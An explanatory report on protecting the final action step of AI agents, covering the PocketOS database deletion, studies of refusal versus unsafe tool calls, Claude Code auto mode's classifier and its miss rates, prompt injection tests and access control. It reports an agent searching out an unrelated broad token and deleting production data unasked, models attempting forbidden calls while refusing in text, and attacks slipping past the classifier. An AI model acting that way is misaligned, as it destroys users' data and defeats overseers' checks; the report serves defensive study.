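# Guaranteeing the safety of the final action step for AI agents that act in the world

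## How an AI agent's output becomes an effect in the world

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, move money and run equipment. The model produces only text. The software reads part of that text as instructions and executes them, so a line of output can become a payment, a deleted database, a sent message or a moving machine. An effect is any such change outside the agent's own computation.

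The final action step is the short interval between the model's finished output and its effect in the world. The goal of protecting this step is to make a bad action fail even after the model has proposed it, which is a narrower task than training the model to propose good actions.

### From request to effect

Suppose an online shop lets its AI support agent refund customers. A customer sends a request, saying that the goods in order 1182 arrived broken and asking for $40 back. The model forms a plan to look up the order, check the delivery and refund the money. This plan may or may not appear as text. The model then outputs a tool call, which is structured text that gives a function name and arguments for other software to execute, such as `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40.00)`. At this point no money has moved, and the shop's software could still discard the call.

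Instead, that software turns the call into an instruction to the shop's payment provider. It looks up which card payment belongs to order 1182, fills in the currency, and attaches a credential, which is a secret (such as a token or key) that the receiving system accepts as proof of authority. The provider's payment interface is the effector, the component that produces the effect. It checks the credential and sends $40 to the customer's card. The provider can't tell a mistaken refund from a proper one because it receives only a payment instruction with a valid credential, and none of the conversation.

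*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this chain. Software turns a request into a goal, the goal into a plan, and the plan into tool calls, then fixes a concrete operation with all its parameters. The final operation can differ considerably from the original request. In the refund example, the amount could become $400, the order number could become 1128, or the lookup could pick the wrong one of two card payments. Reading the tool call would not reveal that last error. Circumstances can also change while the chain runs. A manager may approve the refund at noon, a colleague may refund the same order by phone at 12:05, and the agent's approved instruction may go out at 12:10.

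Wu and colleagues define the execution boundary as the last "scoped mediation point" where a system can still refuse a proposed action before it has any effect outside the system. If the payment provider enforces its own refund limits, the boundary for the shop's refunds is at the provider. If the provider pays any request made with a valid key, the boundary is on the shop's server, just before it sends the instruction.

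"Scoped" in that definition means that the boundary covers only declared kinds of action along declared paths. The same $40 might also leave through the staff's admin page, or through an old script that holds a copy of the payment key, and a check on the agent's tool calls would not catch either. Whether every path to an effect crosses the boundary depends on how the particular system is built and configured, and Wu and colleagues say that their specification cannot determine this.

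### Actions that a database cannot roll back

Mistakes do little harm until the agent's output crosses the boundary and takes effect in the world. Before then, software can discard a bad plan and ask the model for another, and running a calculation twice does no more harm than running it once. Repeating an action after that point can do harm. For example, sending a $40 refund twice pays out $80.

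Database engineers met this problem long before there were agents. Jim Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, gave it the vocabulary that still fits best. A transaction groups several actions so that either all of them take effect or none do. If something fails halfway, the database aborts the transaction and uses a log to restore the old values. Gray sorted actions by how they fare under this scheme:

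- Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing.
- Protected actions, such as ordinary changes to database records, are ones the system can undo and must undo if the transaction aborts.
- Real actions cannot be undone once done. His examples were operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings.

In a later interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's he added drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

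A system cannot use its log to take back banknotes that a machine has dispensed, so Gray's design defers real actions. The system first records the action in a log and performs it only when the transaction commits, meaning that its outcome is final. Each deferred action has an identifier, such as a sequence number, so that a system restarting after a crash can recognise and drop duplicates. In the refund example, the shop's server would mark order 1182 as refunded, commit that change, and only then instruct the payment provider to issue the refund.

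This prevents money from leaving on behalf of a transaction that later aborts, but it does not check whether the refund was right. After commit, the only remedy is what Gray called a compensating transaction, a later action that offsets the first. His example is a second payment to someone who was underpaid. Compensation is often worse than undoing the action would be. A shop that has refunded the wrong person can try to charge the card again, but the customer may dispute the charge or may have closed the account. If the agent has emailed one customer's address to another, asking the recipient to delete the message does little to restore the first customer's privacy.

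Gray also saw that the categories depend on whose perspective one takes. A travel agent who has booked a flight cannot abort the booking, because for the airline that transaction is complete. The agent can only ask for a cancellation, and only if the airline offers one. So whether an effect is reversible depends less on the command than on what the receiving system provides. Whether a company could reverse a deletion it suffered in April 2026 depended on this.

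### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its database with a cloud provider called Railway and used Cursor, a coding agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The two main accounts of what happened both come from interested parties. Railway has described the mechanism, and PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, is the source for what the agent was doing beforehand.

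According to Crane, quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes before they reach customers. It ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had told it to delete anything, but it deleted a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files, to fix the mismatch.

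To do that, the agent needed authority over Railway's systems. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, reports that the agent found a long-lived token on the user's machine that worked for Railway's API, the interface through which programs give the service commands. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* adds that the token was in an unrelated file and was meant for managing custom web domains. Railway issues tokens at several levels, down to a single project or a single environment within one, but this one had the broadest level, which covered everything in the account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's setup process did not make it obvious which level to pick.

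The agent then sent a single request that called the function `volumeDelete`, identified the production volume, which held live customer data, and included the token. As it normally did, Railway's API authenticated the caller and then ran the command. The deletion was immediate, and the API offered no way to undo it. If a person had clicked the same deletion in Railway's web dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before carrying it out. It has since extended that delay to the API. Crane said the whole thing took nine seconds and complained that no one had been asked to confirm at any step.

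Abdelwahab explains that the deletion cascaded from the volume to its backups, which then looked unavailable in Railway's interface. But Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, even for customers who have not set up their own, and Leib attributes the recovery to these. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of reaching Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete.

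The data was restored, but rental firms had no access to customer records and bookings during an outage of more than 30 hours, according to *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026). The Deep Dive reports that the firms had to piece together months of bookings by hand.

Sources disagree about the day of the deletion. Crane's post of Saturday 25 April, quoted in Cape Argus (2026), dates it to "yesterday afternoon", which is Friday 24 April, but Leib and Farrant both imply Saturday. The OECD's incident database entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, does not mention that the data was recovered, so anyone who relies on it alone will think the loss was permanent.

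Much of the press coverage focused on the agent's "confession", a text it produced when Crane asked for an explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such a text is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model writes it afterwards in answer to a question. The deletion request is better evidence, and it shows fairly precisely where the failure occurred. Railway's API was the last point at which the deletion could have been refused. It correctly confirmed that the token was genuine and covered the volume, but it did not check whether anyone wanted the volume deleted.

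### The claim that existing safeguards leave the step open

Sangam Das, an independent author, argues that this weakness is general. Das (2026), in *Stopping AI Hallucinations and Unsafe Acts from Becoming Real-World Consequences (DAS Protocols)*, writes that moderation, access control, TEEs, simulation and after-the-fact audit "all leave the final transition from computation to consequence under-protected". (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated area that protects running code and data and can prove which code it loaded.)

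Das argues that none of these safeguards authorizes the specific action. Moderation judges content, access control determines who may request an operation, and a TEE protects the computation that leads up to it. Simulation estimates what an action would do, but the estimate is only advice unless something acts on it. An audit log records the action afterward. Das points out that a company may have approved the model, the workflow and the tools without approving the particular payment about to be sent. He proposes an architecture that ties permission to the individual action.

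The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper circulated through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Das filed it as an independent submission, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It expires in March 2027, and its front matter says to cite it only as work in progress. An appendix lists 32 Indian provisional patent applications and 11 international ones on related material, and Das notes that commercial use of his architecture may require a licence. He therefore stands to gain if readers accept that existing tools fall short. His argument could still be right, and it should be judged on its merits.

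Das is also more cautious in his detailed sections than in his abstract. In the detailed sections, he says that moderation systems "do not necessarily control" the final boundary, which is hard to dispute and much weaker than saying that they leave it under-protected. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company and so also have a commercial interest, study the same boundary and explicitly decline to call existing mechanisms generally insufficient. They argue that established policy languages, capability systems and monitors can supply most of what the boundary needs, but that there is no agreed way to join them.

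In the PocketOS case, access control was present at the boundary and let the deletion through, as Das would expect. But a token limited to the staging environment would have stopped the same request at the same point, and Railway already offered such tokens. This contradicts the broad version of Das's claim, that access control as such leaves the step open. A narrower version still holds: the presence of one of these safeguards somewhere in a system does not show whether a given act can get through. Determining that requires examining what each mechanism establishes about the act, and at which point in the chain.

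### Guarantees and failure rates

A guarantee is a property that holds whenever its stated assumptions hold, while a low failure rate is a measurement of how often something went wrong in a set of trials. Descriptions of AI products often confuse the two. Under harder conditions than those in the trials, the failure rate can rise, but the guarantee still holds if its assumptions do.

Suppose the shop wants to be sure that its agent never refunds more than $50 on one order. It puts a check in front of the payment provider that adds up earlier refunds on the order and refuses any refund that would bring the total above $50. The limit holds if every refund passes through the check, the check never approves two simultaneous refunds that together push the total over the limit, the agent cannot change the limit, and the provider pays exactly the approved amount. Under these conditions, the agent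 cannot exceed the limit, however persuasive a customer's message is or however badly the model misreads it. The guarantee covers only the amount, so the agent could still refund $40 to a customer who is owed nothing.

Now suppose the shop relies instead on a second model that reviews each refund and misses one bad refund in a hundred. That may be excellent for catching honest mistakes, but a fraudster can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, which can make matters worse, because a fraudster who finds a wording that works can use it again. The 1% miss rate was also measured on test refunds, and an attacker has no reason to send requests that resemble them.

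Failure rates are still useful for judgements that no fixed rule can enforce. Whether a customer really received broken goods is one such judgement, and a low failure rate may be all that anyone can offer for it. Gray estimated something similar for databases: even with perfect hardware and software, at least one transaction in a hundred would fail because of errors in data entry or authorization. A database that guarantees a transaction happens entirely or not at all still cannot guarantee that the clerk typed the right amount.

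A guarantee fails when one of its assumptions is false, often without any sign beforehand. Wu and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their specification does not establish, including that the evidence behind a decision is true, that no path bypasses the check, and that the effector carries out what the check approved. Someone has to secure each of these separately in the deployed system. At PocketOS, work in the separate staging environment could not harm production as long as the agent could not reach a credential that gave access to production. A forgotten token in an unrelated file made that assumption false, and nobody found out until the agent used it.

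## Reviewing each action: output moderation, action classifiers and human approval

When the request to delete PocketOS's production volume reached Railway, the API checked only that the token was genuine and covered the volume. A reviewer at that point could have checked whether anyone wanted the deletion. Developers use three kinds of reviewer. Moderation models look for harmful content in text, action classifiers judge whether a proposed tool call is harmful or beyond what the user asked for, and people read a request and decide whether to approve it. Each makes a judgement and can be wrong, so its value depends on what it examines and how often it errs.

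### How a moderation model scores text

A content moderation model is a classifier trained on labelled examples to recognise certain kinds of harmful text. OpenAI's developer guide to its moderation model lists thirteen categories of harm, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. For each category, the model returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 that the text contains such content. It also returns a single flag for text it classifies as potentially harmful.

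The model learns to recognize harmful text from its training examples. OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers* describes sentence templates with a blank that produced a hateful example when filled with a demographic group and a harmless one when filled with an object such as "black blanket". Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised an earlier version's score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

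A score doesn't block anything by itself, so the developer has to write a rule that uses it. The wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *openai moderation* rejects a text if OpenAI's flag is set or if the highest category score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also rejects more harmless text. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals, not as automatic blocking decisions. A refusal can trigger the flag because it discusses the harmful thing it refuses. An update to the moderation model can also make an old threshold wrong.

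Suppose the online shop's refund agent outputs `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=400.00)` when the customer asked for $40. The line contains no threat, slur or advice on committing a crime, so a moderation model should give it scores near zero, and those scores would be correct. The error is that the call doesn't match the customer's request, and none of the thirteen categories covers such a mismatch.

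According to OpenAI's guide, the service moderates a tool call's arguments and output, but not the tool's name or description. If an agent had a tool named `volumeDelete`, the moderation model would receive the volume's identifier but not the word "delete". Even with the name, the model could not detect that the volume held live customer data.

Yang (2026), in *AgentTrust*, makes a similar criticism of Llama Guard, Meta's moderation model. Its verdict on a command that erases a whole disk depends on the surrounding text, even though the deletion is irreversible regardless. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) distinguishes harmful content, which is visible in a request or action itself, from unsafe tool use, which is a mismatch between an action and the tool it invokes, the authorization behind it, or the source of the instruction. Most existing guard models learned to detect unsafe messages,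 and they perform poorly on records of what agents did. *ToolSafe* (2026) reaches the same judgement about ShieldGemma, PolyGuard and WildGuard, which are also moderation models.

Moderation is better suited to actions whose effect is itself a text, such as an email to a customer or a public post. The model then checks the text that could do the harm, provided that the software waits for the scores before sending anything.

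### Whether refusal in text carries over to tool calls

Developers also train language models to refuse harmful requests, and they test this training mostly in chat. These tests would also be evidence about a model's actions if a model that refuses in text never makes the harmful tool call. Several studies in 2026 examined whether models behave this way, and their results differ widely.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote each harmful request in three versions: as plain chat, with tools available, and with tools plus wording that puts pressure on the model. The requests came from finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules in code decided whether a call was unsafe, for instance because it asked for protected health data or left a required approval number empty. The main measure counts only the requests that a model had refused in chat:

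divergence = (requests refused in chat but followed by an unsafe call when tools were available) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

Across five open models, divergence with ordinary tool prompts ranged from 10% to 52%. Qwen3-14B had the highest figure, although it looked like one of the safer models in chat, where it refused 75% of harmful requests. Command R 7B had the lowest because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, cut Gemma 3 27B's divergence from 25% to 3% but left Qwen's at 39%.

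Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models, and in each one found a direction in the internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests in chat. Weak activation along that direction predicted unsafe tool calls fairly well in all five models. But when they restored the activation to its chat level, only 13% to 34% of unsafe calls disappeared in four of the models. In Gemma, 90% disappeared, almost always because the model stopped calling tools at all. The study is a limited guide to deployed agents because its models are small by current standards and no tool actually ran. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, which may account for part of the gap.

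Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, had earlier tested six frontier models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 17,420 runs with mock tools. They counted the runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in its final message. There were 219 such runs, across all six models, even when the system prompt told the models to check authorization before each call. When the prompt instead encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 had attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs that ended in a refusal (211 of 266), compared with about 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

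These rates come from a hard test, since five of the seven harmful scenarios in each domain used jailbreaks, wordings designed to defeat a model's safety training. The scoring also covered only the last message, so in some runs the model may have fetched the data first and refused afterwards. A late refusal can still keep the data from the person who asked for it, but it can't stop a payment that has already gone through.

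In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) found almost no such cases. They ran 400 scenarios on each of four models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a refusal occurred together with an unsafe call in one of the 1,600 runs. In that run, Claude refused to make a system's password file readable by everyone, but at the same time set permissions that were slightly narrower and still inappropriate. Compared with Cartagena and Teixeira, the study used some newer models, different scenarios and a stricter definition, which required the refusal and the call to coincide.

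The agents in this study still made an unsafe tool call in 10.6% of runs, nearly always without refusing anything. Verma and colleagues, whose company offers the guardrail they tested, compared reviewing the model's text before letting the tool run with reviewing the proposed call itself. On average across the four models, text review lowered the unsafe rate to 8.1% and call review lowered it to 7.7%. The difference between the two was not statistically significant. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, text review worked better than call review (2.4% against 6.8%), because when that model refused in words, it usually did not call the tool. The other three models' text gave little indication of what they would do.

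Whether refusals carry over therefore depends on the model, so developers have to measure it for the model they use. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports a pilot in which fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals also reduced harmful tool calls in three combinations of model and training recipe. The same recipe made Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stop calling tools for harmless requests too. The researchers ran each training only once.

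### How Claude Code's auto mode reviews a call

An action classifier examines the proposed call. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second language model decides whether the action can go ahead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on most paid plans from 14 August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it has since become the default on every plan, and in an update of 22 October Anthropic said that most of its Claude apps would follow.

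Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, explains which actions reach the classifier. Tools that only read or search skip it, as do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter. Edits to files inside the project folder skip it too, on the reasoning that developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. Auto mode also suspends any user rule broad enough to let arbitrary code skip the classifier.

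For each of these actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Auto mode withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved a deletion. It also withholds tool output to protect the classifier against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read. If a file tells the agent to post the project's passwords to an outside address, the classifier receives only the user's request and the call that would send the passwords, and it can refuse the call because the user did not ask for anything like it. A separate scanner checks tool output for injections and adds a warning before the agent reads it.

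Under this design, if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123, the classifier cannot check whether the agent found that ID in the job list or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When it gave the classifier the withheld material, performance on its test set of overreaching actions fell. When it withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

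The classifier works in two stages. The first outputs only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt, and most actions pass it quickly. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same material and reasons step by step before allowing or blocking the call. Both stages apply more than twenty rules against destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review. In both stages, only the user's words can authorize an action, so anything the agent decides on its own counts as unauthorized. A request to "clean up my branches" therefore does not authorize deleting a batch of them.

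In one of Anthropic's examples of what auto mode should block, an agent meets a login error and, without asking, searches configuration files for other tokens that might work. This closely resembles the PocketOS case. The Cursor agent at PocketOS did not run under auto mode, so the case does not show whether the classifier would have caught the search or the deletion.

Because the classifier takes the user's words as consent, it offers little protection against a bad instruction from the user. *Ajar* (2026) found that auto mode allowed every test call when the instruction for it was in the user's input. Anthropic has made some exceptions, which it calls hard denies. The main one is data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets somewhere external. The classifier is instructed never to approve such an action, even at the user's request, but it can fail to recognise one. A user who wants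 the action anyway must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add hard denies of their own.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route without working around the refusal. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. When it runs unattended, it ends the process instead. This limits how often an agent can keep trying, but if each of three attempts had an independent 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one would succeed about 43% of the time.

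### How often the classifier is wrong

That 17% is the miss rate Anthropic published in March for real overreaching actions. The test set was 52 actions from its own employees' sessions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, the system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data.

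The second stage accounts for much of the 17% miss rate. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the overreaching actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary calls, which would have made the agent tiresome to use. The second stage removed nearly all of those false alarms but let through more of the overreaching actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had flagged the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it treated a request to "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared repository.

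Outside researchers found a much worse figure in April. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not. The agent had to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in a list that also held similarly named jobs, some belonging to other people. A fixed policy determined which items the user had authorized. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 touched an unauthorized item, and auto mode let 115 of those 142 through.

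| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real use at Anthropic, March 2026 (Anthropic) | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ambiguous requests, every action (Ji and colleagues) | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Ambiguous requests, only actions that the classifier checked (Ji and colleagues) | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |

Part of the difference comes from actions that the classifier never received. Of the 253 actions, 93 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a check, and 51 of those were unsafe. In one example, auto mode blocked a command to cancel someone else's job but allowed an edit that removed the same job from a file called `jobs.json`, which held the actual state of the job system. The test environment made such edits more likely because agents often could not find the usual command and edited the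 file instead. An edit to a source file in an ordinary software project can be reversed, but Anthropic's reason for skipping the check fails when the project folder holds live operational data.

Most of the gap remains when only the checked actions are counted. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, so their test consists almost entirely of the consent question, which Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's weak point. They say their result does not contradict the 17%, because the two figures come from different workloads. Another language model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Auto mode raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to only 32.8%.

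Anthropic reported newer tests in August. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the attacks that had succeeded. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. These included attacks Anthropic had studied, but Apollo also tested the classifier on a set it had withheld from Anthropic. On this set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

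A second company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Little of this result is due to the classifier, because the same models let through an average of only 0.09% of attempts with no permission checks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol let through 5.83% with the automatic reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.03% without the reviewer.

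The ten runs of each scenario are also not independent tests. No attack succeeded in the 72 scenarios, but that result is statistically compatible with attacks succeeding in about 4% of similar scenarios, and an attacker can use scenarios unlike those tested. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that a researcher named Rehberger got past auto mode with an injection that was not in the tested set.

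### How well people review commands

Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on the alternative, which in Claude Code was a person answering permission prompts. To measure how well people do this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially prepared environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it caused no damage.

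The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only 6 that auto mode allowed, which leaves 110 that got past both. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

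The study has several limits, and most of them favour the classifier. Anthropic was testing its own product and published the result when it announced that product as the default. The testers worked on code that was not theirs, and mistakes had no consequences for them. Someone guarding their own employer's database might read more carefully. Each tester faced only one planted command, so the study did not measure how people respond after they have caught a dangerous command or suffered from one. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so the study did not test the classifier on unclear cases, where it did very badly in the test by Ji and colleagues. A reviewer can reach any catch rate by blocking enough commands, but Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in this study.

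These objections still cannot easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points, and evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways, such as how risky their work was.

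Many users had stopped reviewing anyway. About 62% had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. When Claude Code did ask, users approved 97% of requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. Most requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users were careless. But after approving forty harmless commands, a person has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Engineers call the resulting loss of attention approval fatigue, and the fall from 17% to 5% in the tester study is consistent with it.

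### Designing an approval request

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them, but only 3% of its requests for single actions. So they do read plans and are willing to say no, though this isn't evidence that they notice dangers in them. Some rejections surely reflect taste, since a developer may dislike a safe approach. Unlike a routine shell command, a plan comes up rarely, describes the work in terms the user cares about, and leaves a real choice open.

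For human approval to be meaningful, an agent should therefore ask for it rarely. It should ask a person to approve the plan before work begins, and any single action that nobody can undo. A fixed rule or a classifier can decide everything else, with a person as the fallback when the classifier keeps blocking. No study here has tested this arrangement as a whole, and it is inferred from how people behaved. Both kinds of approval are needed. At PocketOS, a plan to fix a credential mismatch would have looked harmless, because the agent chose to delete the volume only later.

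The request should also state the consequence. If the prompt reads "Allow issue_refund(order=1182, amount=400.00)?", a busy employee has to remember what order 1182 cost. A better prompt would state that the agent is about to send $400 to the customer's card, that the customer asked for $40, and that the shop may be unable to get the money back. The software should take these facts from the order system, not from the agent's description, for the same reason that auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from its classifier. In the PocketOS case, the decisive facts were that the volume belonged to production and that the API offered no undo, neither of which is apparent from a volume identifier.

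Sometimes a reviewer cannot tell from a command what it will do. In a case described in *Shall We Approve?* (2026), auto mode allowed a command that the user had requested, but the command also dropped three database tables. A report of its observed effects showed this. An approval also gives little protection if the call can change afterwards, so the system has to tie each approval to the exact arguments the person saw.

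Anthropic's advice to its users fits this division of labour. It still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when the agent makes high-stakes changes to production systems, even though its testers caught so few dangerous commands. The advice is consistent with that result if reviewers carefully examine a single important change rather than approve a long series of actions by routine.

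### What review establishes

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) observes that existing guardrails mostly reduce risk empirically and do not enforce limits on behaviour. Human or automated review likewise has only some probability of catching a bad action, so it cannot guarantee that the action won't happen. Auto mode's miss rates varied so much between workloads that a company can learn its own rate only by testing with its own tools, data and typical requests.

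The number of bad actions that get through also depends on how many the agent proposes, and adding a reviewer does not by itself make it propose fewer. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls about as often whether or not software was blocking them, although their test could not have detected a small difference. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four production secrets, writing that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The software blocked the requests, which would otherwise have succeeded.

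A developer can guarantee how the system behaves when the reviewer gives no verdict. A moderation service can return an error instead of scores, a classifier can time out, and a person can be asleep. Software that carries on in these cases treats a missing verdict as approval. Software that fails closed instead refuses an action whenever a required check cannot be completed. Yang's AgentTrust, a program that checks tool calls before they run, does this by holding an action for further review if its judging model is unreachable or its own code crashes, and 13 automated tests confirm that behaviour. Failing closed ensures that no call passes the checkpoint merely because the reviewer gave no verdict, but the reviewer can still approve the wrong call.

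## Deciding who may act and on what machine: access control and trusted execution

Access control applies a fixed rule to who is calling, which operation the caller wants, and which resource it would affect. The rule doesn't assess whether the action is sensible, so a persuasive message can't change the result as it might with a reviewer. The system always refuses a caller without permission, provided it checks every request and the caller can't get someone else's credential. This guarantee doesn't prevent harmful actions by callers who have permission. It also depends on the machine that runs the check, so this section covers trusted execution too.

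### Identity, roles and scopes

A system first establishes the caller's identity, usually from a credential, and then looks up what that identity may do. Administrators usually attach permissions to roles and assign people or programs to those roles, rather than listing permissions for each person. In the online shop, a support role might allow reading orders and issuing refunds, while a finance role might also allow changing the bank account that receives the shop's income. A token can carry a further limit, called its scope. If a finance manager creates a token scoped to refunds, a program using it can issue refunds but cannot change the bank account, even though the manager can.

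Roles and scopes are ways to apply the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in a 1975 tutorial on protecting information in computers. Under this principle, each program and user should have only the authority the job requires. For the refund agent, this means its own identity instead of an employee's login, a role that covers orders and refunds, and a payment key that works only for refunds.

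With all this in place, the payment provider accepts `issue_refund(order=1182, amount=40.00)`. It would also accept a refund of $400 if the order cost that much, a refund on order 1128 instead of 1182, or a refund to a customer whose goods arrived intact. In every case, the caller, the operation and the kind of resource are all permitted. The shop could limit the permission to order 1182, which would block the refund on order 1128, but the amount and the reason could still be wrong.

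Common software for building agents leaves this gap open by default. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He found no mandatory check, enabled by default, on the values in a tool call before the call takes effect. LangChain and LlamaIndex confirm that the named tool exists and that the arguments have the right form, so they reject the word "banana" as an amount but accept 400.00. The Stripe toolkit restricts the agent to a list of actions and to the scope of its key, then forwards the amount, customer and payment reference that the model supplied.

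Mellafe Zuvic, an independent researcher, audited particular versions of the code and offers his own control to fill the gap. Stripe's servers may apply further checks that the public code does not show. Developers can also add their own approval step or rules on the tool's arguments. The audit shows that they have to, because giving an agent a refund tool does not determine which refunds it may issue.

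### The confused deputy

Sometimes a program has permission to take an action that the person requesting it does not. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write any file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

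The compiler was working as its programmers intended. Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed its own permission to write statistics and the user's permission to write debugging output, but the operating system gave it no way to specify which one it was using. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and programs also needed permission for things other than files.

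Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize the holder to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user without a capability for the billing file cannot send the output there, even if they know the file's name.

For agents, *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes the problem with a set R of permitted pairs, each consisting of a subject and a resource. An agent is a confused deputy if it accesses a resource for a user when

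(user, resource) ∉ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R.

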